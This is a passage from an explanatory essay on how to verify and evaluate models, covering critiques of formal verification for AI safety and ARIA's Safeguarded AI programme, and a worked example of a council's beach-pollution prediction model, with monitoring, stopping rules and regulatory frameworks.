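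Engineers can also check the world model while the system is running. After the pump's first dose, the concentration is 2 milligrams per litre, and under the original model it should be no more than 1.6 an hour later. A monitor that measured 1.8 could stop the pump long before the patient was in danger. This works because the drug builds up slowly and stopping the pump is safe. A monitor would be much less help if the first dose caused a fatal allergic reaction, or if the system were a drone already too close to a wall to turn away.

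For such cases, the same reply describes a design with two controllers. Before the advanced controller acts, the verifier checks that a simpler backup could still return the system to safety afterwards, so it has to look only a few steps ahead. The verifier still needs a correct account of what the backup can do, but that may be much easier to get than a model of everything the advanced controller might cause.

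### Biology and society

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson doubts that formal verification can provide strong guarantees against the most serious threats from AI. His first example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to rule out certain software faults, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed. According to one analysis he cites, software accounts for only about 20 percent of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

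Biology is much harder to model than a landing. Dalrymple and colleagues hope to verify that machines for making DNA won't produce anything harmful. Dickson replies that predicting precisely how a new virus would affect people requires simulating years in the life of a human body. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a specially simplified cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Data would be a problem too, since Google scientists needed 1.4 petabytes to map about a millionth of a human brain.

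Society may be even harder to model. To prove that a chatbot's answer won't mislead anyone, a modeller would have to know who will read it and what they will do with it. Even specifying what counts as misleading is difficult, because a true statement can mislead people when someone repeats it out of context.

A reader commenting on Dickson's essay objects that he is attacking a more ambitious proposal than the one Dalrymple and colleagues made. One of their examples is a machine that provably can't make certain known pathogens. Its verifier could check each order against a list, without simulating the human body. This is a good answer for pathogens on the list, but it doesn't protect against new ones. As the proposers narrow a specification to make it provable, users have more reason to ask whether it still covers the danger.

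Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if AI systems become capable enough to carry out complicated plans reliably, accurate world models must be possible. That doesn't show that people could read or audit those models. An AI system might predict human behaviour well with a model as opaque as any other large network. Dalrymple and colleagues recognize that an interpretable model of human behaviour may not be accurate, and suggest instead specifying a set of things people might do. As with the pump, a set wide enough to include everything people do may leave the system with few permitted actions.

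Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues more generally in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the framework moves the problem instead of solving it, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather spend the time working out directly what could go wrong. But moving a problem can be useful. For the pump, it replaces a question about every possible output of a neural network with one about how quickly patients' bodies clear a drug, which a pharmacologist can study. There is no comparable question for a chatbot that talks to millions of people.

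### Wrong requirements

A proof can also fail to prevent harm because the specification is wrong. The pump's specification requires only that the concentration not exceed 10. A pump that never gives the drug would meet it, and a patient who needed the drug could die.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who studies accidents in complex systems, writes in *Are you sure your software will not kill anyone?* that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements". The programs did what their specifications asked, but the specifications were unsafe. She adds that formal verification can show only that two formal models are consistent with each other. egdaylight, a blogger on the history of computing, groups her with Smith, who had said much the same in 1985.

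If Leveson is right, engineers who want to prevent accidents should spend more of their effort deciding what a system must do and whom to consult about it. The nurses who will use the pump, for example, may know that patients' kidneys can fail during treatment. Writing a formal specification can also help, because it forces the designers to state assumptions they might otherwise leave vague. It doesn't help with assumptions that occur to nobody, as with the moon at Thule.

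### Safeguarded AI in Britain

The largest test of these ideas is probably the £59 million Safeguarded AI programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body. Dalrymple designed the programme, and the original plan was to show that advanced AI could work in critical industries behind a "gatekeeper", a system that lets through only actions it has verified as safe.

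The programme has since changed direction. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained why he had stopped selecting a team to develop the machine-learning part, for which ARIA had set aside £18 million. AI companies were progressing faster than he had expected, so he thought many of the necessary capabilities would soon arrive anyway. The money went to tools that help people and AI systems write mathematical models and proofs.

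Programme director Nora Ammann's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), gives another reason for the change. International agreement on using gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient. It is due to end in 2027 and now focuses first on cybersecurity, where ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight projects sharing £22 million. ARIA dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications but let first-round projects finish. One of these projects has built mathematical models of pharmaceutical supply chains after interviewing more than 80 people who work in them.

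ARIA gave other reasons for these changes, so they don't show that adequate models of physical systems are impossible. But the programme has moved towards software, where the critics' objections are weakest. The rules of a programming language are written down, so a world model of software can be far more complete than one of a patient or an economy. Ammann cites an earlier American programme in which formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers, even aboard a helicopter with people in it. She suggests that in fields such as epidemiology, where causes are uncertain, verification of scientific models may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness.

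ARIA also invites proposals for security software with machine-checked proofs "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions". Independent testers will attack each verified system. Anyone who buys such software should read the threat model before the proof. If the threat model assumes that attackers never obtain an employee's password, the buyer needs some other protection against stolen passwords.

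## Reaching a verdict and keeping it current

An evaluator who has tested a model's predictions, structure and effects still has to say whether anyone should use it. The results often conflict, and Parker observes that evaluators usually leave this last step implicit. She thinks philosophers' theories of evidence could guide this step, but that someone still has to work out how.

### Combining evidence that conflicts

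Suppose a coastal council tests its seawater for bacteria from sewage. The laboratory takes a day, so swimmers learn on Tuesday that the water was unsafe on Monday. A company offers a learned model that predicts each morning, from the weather, tides and river flow, whether the water is unsafe. The council hopes to use it all summer and writes this claim:

> From May to September, the model will send lifeguards an alert to close the beach on the first morning of at least 95 percent of pollution episodes and on at most 10 percent of safe mornings.

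The evaluator finds two reasons to accept the model. Its inputs include the main things that affect bacteria in seawater, such as sunlight, which kills them, and rivers, which carry them. The council also ran the model for two summers at 12 widely separated beaches without acting on its predictions. The model caught all 64 pollution episodes and would have closed the beach on 7 percent of safe mornings. But both summers were dry. When the evaluator tested the model on a neighbouring council's records, it missed 10 of the 25 episodes that had followed heavy rain.

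With a checklist, evaluators would check whether the model has suitable inputs, passes a direct test and passes an indirect one. If the council requires a yes on all three, it will reject a model that works well in dry weather, but if it requires only two, it will accept the model for use after storms as well, and people will swim in sewage. A checklist helps evaluators remember what to examine, but it doesn't show how much each answer matters or which part of the claim it concerns.

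Parker sees signs of an informal Bayesian approach in work on climate models by Christoph Baumberger and colleagues. Confidence in a model rises or falls with each piece of evidence, without an exact calculation. Rough numbers make the reasoning easier to follow. The evaluator starts with the odds that the claim is true and multiplies them by a ratio for each piece of evidence:

ratio = P(evidence | claim true) / P(evidence | claim false)

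Here are the evaluator's estimates for the original claim and for a narrower one that excludes mornings after heavy rain. Both start at even odds.

| Evidence | Ratio for the whole summer | Ratio without recent heavy rain |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable inputs | 2 | 2 |
| All 64 episodes caught in dry summers | 2 | 10 |
| 10 of 25 episodes missed after heavy rain | 1/6 | 1 |
| Resulting odds | 2/3, or 40% | 20, or 95% |

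The 64 episodes add little support to the original claim because a model that fails only after storms would have caught them too. They strongly support the narrower claim. A model that catches 95 percent of dry-weather episodes has a 4 percent chance of catching 64 in a row (0.95⁶⁴), while one that catches 99 percent has a 53 percent chance. The ratio is about 14, which the evaluator cautiously lowers to 10.

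All these ratios are judgements, and another evaluator might choose different ones. Multiplying them assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent once we know whether the claim is true. If the company had chosen the inputs because they worked well on the same 64 episodes, the evaluator would count much of the same evidence twice.

The philosopher Deborah Mayo offers an alternative that needs no starting odds. In her account, a claim passes a severe test if the results agree with it and probably would not have agreed if it were false. The two dry summers severely tested the narrower claim about catching episodes, since a model that caught 95 percent or fewer would have had at most a 4 percent chance of passing. But they could not reveal a failure after storms, so the original claim has not been severely tested.

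Mayo's approach also shows how narrowing a claim can go wrong. If the evaluator had searched the results for conditions that suited the model, some would have looked good by chance, and a claim limited to those conditions would not have passed a severe test. Here the limit has an independent reason, because the town's sewers overflow into the sea when more than 20 millimetres of rain falls in two days. But severity describes how well a particular test probes a claim, so it's less clear how to weigh the suitable inputs, which aren't a test result. The evaluator can use severity to decide how much weight to give each test, and rough odds to see whether the conflicting evidence changes the decision.

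### How strong the evidence must be

The council also has to decide whether 95 percent is enough. Philosophers call the chance of error in accepting or rejecting a claim inductive risk, and many argue that the worse a wrong acceptance would be, the stronger the evidence for it should be. Suppose using an adequate model would bring a benefit B, and using an inadequate one would cause a harm H. If p is the probability that the model is adequate, using it is worthwhile on average when pB is greater than (1 − p)H, or

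p/(1 − p) > H/B

If the council thinks the harm would be 15 times as large as the benefit, it needs odds above 15. The narrower claim has odds of 20 and the original claim has odds of 2/3, so only the narrower use is acceptable. If an inadequate model could lead to deaths, the council might put the harm at 100 times the benefit, and even the narrower use would then need more evidence. Rejecting a good model would also do harm, because swimmers would keep learning about pollution a day late.

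Some philosophers reply that an evaluator should report only the probability and let the council weigh the harm. Richard Rudner had already answered this in 1953, pointing out that anyone who reports a probability has accepted that the evidence for it is good enough. The evaluator lowered the ratio from 14 to 10 to be cautious, so the wish to protect swimmers had already influenced the 95 percent figure.

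Sullivan (2022), in *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models*, argues that higher stakes raise two separate demands, one of which is for outside evidence that connects the data and the model to the phenomenon. She discusses a study of racial bias in American police stops, whose data recorded each driver's race as the officer perceived it. The researchers suggested that asking the drivers, or having a third party judge from licence photographs, might introduce fewer errors. If a model wrongly finds no bias, governments may fail to act on a real injustice, so how race is recorded matters more here than in a harmless application.

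The other demand is for transparency. A scientist who uses an opaque model to explain something has to find out which features its answers depend on, and then check that this account is faithful to the model. Saliency maps showed that the network that predicts sexual orientation relied heavily on things like makeup and hairstyle rather than on face shape. People have used the theory that faces reveal character to justify racism and eugenics, so Sullivan thinks this network needs a more detailed check than one that recognizes handwritten numbers, even if the more reliable method takes much more computing power.

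Her argument is about explaining and understanding phenomena, and she leaves open whether some high-stakes uses need less transparency. The demand for outside evidence applies easily to the beaches. The case for transparency is weaker where the council has a severe direct test, but knowing how the model uses rainfall could help after storms, when there are few cases to test.

*Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), bases a model's risk on the consequence of a wrong decision and the model's influence on that decision. In one example, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and a model alone determines which trial participants can go home without 24 hours of monitoring in hospital. Influence and consequence are both high, so the risk is high. In another, a model checks the volume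 of liquid in every vial of an injectable drug, but staff also measure a sample from each batch. A wrong decision would still be serious, but the model has less influence, so the FDA rates the risk as medium.

An independent check reduces a model's influence only if its results arrive in time. The council's laboratory is more accurate than the model, but its results come after people have already swum.

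### Writing the verdict

The evaluator could now write:

> The council may use version 3 of the model at its 12 beaches from May to September, on mornings when no more than 20 millimetres of rain has fallen in the previous 48 hours. The model's inputs are suitable, and in two summers of tests it caught all 64 pollution episodes that occurred without heavier rain. At neighbouring beaches, it missed 10 of 25 episodes after heavy rain, so we do not accept it for those conditions. After heavier rain, lifeguards will close the beach until a laboratory sample shows that the water is safe. The duty officer may suspend the model at any time. This verdict ends on September 30 next year, or earlier if the model, its inputs or the sewers change.

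The verdict names the version because the company may release another that behaves differently. It also includes what will replace the model after heavy rain. Without that, lifeguards might leave the beach open by default, in which case the restriction would not protect anyone.

The FDA lists five options for a drug developer whose model has not been shown to be trustworthy enough. The developer can rely more on other evidence, test more rigorously or add training data, introduce controls to reduce the risk, change the modelling approach, or reject or revise the intended use. The council has revised the use and added a control. It could also collect samples after storms, have the company retrain the model on some of them, and test the new version on the rest. If that version did well, the council could write a broader verdict.

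### Why a verdict expires

The model, its users and the conditions can all change after a verdict. The town might build a new sewage outlet, the company might retrain the model, or lifeguards might start using it in October. The FDA notes that some AI models can also adapt by themselves.

Google Flu Trends is a well-documented example of decline. Google launched it in 2008 to estimate from people's searches how many Americans were seeing a doctor with flu-like symptoms, and its early estimates closely matched the official figures published later. But David Lazer and colleagues reported in 2014 that its estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks starting in August 2011. During the 2012–13 season, the estimates were at times about double the official figures. Lazer and colleagues suspected that the errors were partly due to changes in Google's search engine, which had begun to suggest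 health-related searches that people might not otherwise have made. They also found that a simple projection from two-week-old official figures would have been more accurate.

Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015. The official figures had been available all along, so the company could have noticed the problem within a few months of its start. To act on it, someone had to compare the estimates with the official figures regularly and decide how much error was acceptable.

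### Monitoring a model in use

Inputs are usually the quickest thing to monitor, because nobody has to wait for an outcome. The council can check for broken sensors and compare this summer's conditions with those in the test. Banks often make such comparisons with the population stability index:

Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) × ln(aᵢ/eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the share of test cases in range i, and aᵢ is the share of current cases in that range. Suppose 20 percent of test mornings had cold water, 60 percent had mild water and 20 percent had warm water, and this summer the shares are 10, 50 and 40 percent. The index is about 0.23. By a common rule of thumb, a value above 0.1 deserves attention and one above 0.25 indicates a large shift. But like any check on inputs alone, the index can't detect a concept shift, such as one that a new sewage outlet might cause.

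The council therefore has to keep taking laboratory samples, including on days when the beach is closed. If it stopped in order to save money, it could no longer tell whether the model was working. With the samples, it can count missed episodes and check calibration. If the model gives a 10 percent risk on each of 300 mornings, about 30 should turn out to be unsafe. If the mornings were independent, the standard deviation would be

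√(300 × 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 5.2

so 45 unsafe mornings would be strong evidence that the model was underestimating the risk. In practice, pollution often lasts for several days, so the normal variation would be larger and the evidence weaker. The council should also allow for how often it checks. If it runs a test every week that has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, and the weeks are independent, it has a 64 percent chance of at least one false alarm in 20 weeks.

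Some outcomes take a long time to appear. A bank may not know for two years whether a borrower will default, and by then it may have used the same model for thousands of other loans. The bank can check on older loans how well missed payments in the first few months predict default, then watch for them in new loans. It can also limit how much it lends using the model until the first outcomes are known.

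Acting on a prediction can also hide or change its outcome. The bank never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. To find out, it could lend to a small random sample of those who narrowly missed the cut-off, if it can afford the losses and the loans would not harm the borrowers. Closing a beach prevents swimmers from getting ill but does not change the bacteria in the water, so if the council counted illnesses instead of bacteria, correct warnings would look like false alarms. A hospital often cannot separate the outcome it predicted from the effects of its staff's response, so it should record what staff did after each alert and, where possible, introduce the model in stages.

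### Deciding in advance when to stop

People who have paid for a model and grown used to it may find reasons to excuse its mistakes. The council should therefore decide before the summer what would make it stop, and who has the authority to do so. It might adopt these rules:

- If the model misses three of the season's first 20 pollution episodes, the duty officer suspends it.
- If the river or rain sensor fails, lifeguards treat the day as if there had been heavy rain.
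- If the company changes the model, the council tests the new version silently before using it.
- If the stability index passes 0.25, the evaluator investigates within a week, but lifeguards keep using the model.

A model that misses exactly 5 percent of episodes would break the first rule about 8 percent of the time, and one that misses 20 percent would break it about 79 percent of the time. A stricter rule would suspend more bad models but also more good ones, so the choice of rule involves inductive risk too.

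In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital turned off its Epic sepsis alerts because changes in its patients during the COVID-19 pandemic were causing false alarms. A sudden rise in alerts is a useful reason to recheck a model because staff can see it at once, without waiting for a review of patients' records.

### Amsterdam ends a trial

Amsterdam's government stopped an AI project because of its own results. In 2025, Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* described how the city had developed Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications its staff should investigate. The city used a readable model, of the same general kind as the one Caruana and colleagues fitted to pneumonia records, and tested it for bias. An early version wrongly flagged applicants from migrant backgrounds more often than others, so the developers reweighted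 the training cases until the difference had largely gone.

In 2023 the city tried the model on new applications for about three months. The model was biased again, but this time it was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women. It also did no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation, and the city abandoned the project.

The three-month trial may have produced too few cases to rule out chance as the cause of the change in direction. Amsterdam did not have to settle that question, because it wanted a model that was fairer and more effective than its existing process, and the trial gave no good evidence of either. The city had good reason to require such evidence before going further, since wrongly investigating people who depend on welfare can seriously harm them.

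### What official frameworks ask for

In April 2026, three American banking regulators replaced the guidance on models that banks had followed since 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) recommends outcomes analysis, which means comparing a model's outputs with what happened. It also recommends continued monitoring, and review by experts who are independent enough to object and have the influence to get changes made. Under the guidance, a bank that buys a model should still validate it, even if the seller keeps the code secret.

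Unlike the two American documents, the European Union's AI Act is binding law. It places duties on the developers of "high-risk" systems, including many that decide who gets credit or welfare. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 delayed these duties, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

| | US bank guidance | FDA draft guidance | EU AI Act |
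|---|---|---|---|
| Applies to | Statistical and other quantitative models, mainly at banks with over $30 billion in assets | AI that produces evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality | High-risk AI systems |
| Legal force | None of its own | None, and still a draft | Binding from December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028, for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover |
| Evidence about the target | Compare outputs with real outcomes | Compare predictions with observed data that developers did not use in training | Use sufficiently representative data, achieve "appropriate" accuracy and monitor performance in use |
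| Documents | Keep a list of models and record their limits | Write a plan, then report the results and any departures from it | Keep technical records and state the accuracy in the instructions |

The American documents recommend evidence about the target but do not require it. The Federal Reserve says supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for departing from the guidance, though they may act if poor management of models breaks the law or makes the bank unsafe. The guidance excludes simple arithmetic, so it would not cover a formula like Robodebt's division by 26. It also excludes generative and agentic AI, the systems that write text or carry out tasks on their own. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, another of the three regulators, says in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that all three plan to ask for information about how banks use AI, including these systems.

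The FDA's framework is closest to Parker's view. It begins with the question the model will help answer and then defines a "context of use", which states the model's role and what other evidence people will consider. If a person works with the model, the FDA wants developers to test the two together. It also recommends planning how often to monitor the model and what should trigger a new test. But the FDA still marks the guidance as not for implementation, and the guidance does not cover drug discovery.

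The National Law Review's *Beyond Animal Testing* describes another FDA draft, from March 2026, on alternatives to animal experiments, including computer models. One question in the draft is whether a model's physiology and mechanisms correspond to the human biology relevant to the decision. A developer could not answer this question by describing only the model.

The AI Act requires some evidence about the target, because a developer cannot show that data are representative without knowing about the people and places where the system will operate. But it sets no general minimum for accuracy, and for proxies it mainly requires developers to document what they assume the data measure. The company whose software used cost in place of medical need could have written that assumption down without testing it. The Act also requires developers to examine their data for bias, which might have led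 the company to compare its scores with patients' health, but the Act does not require that comparison.
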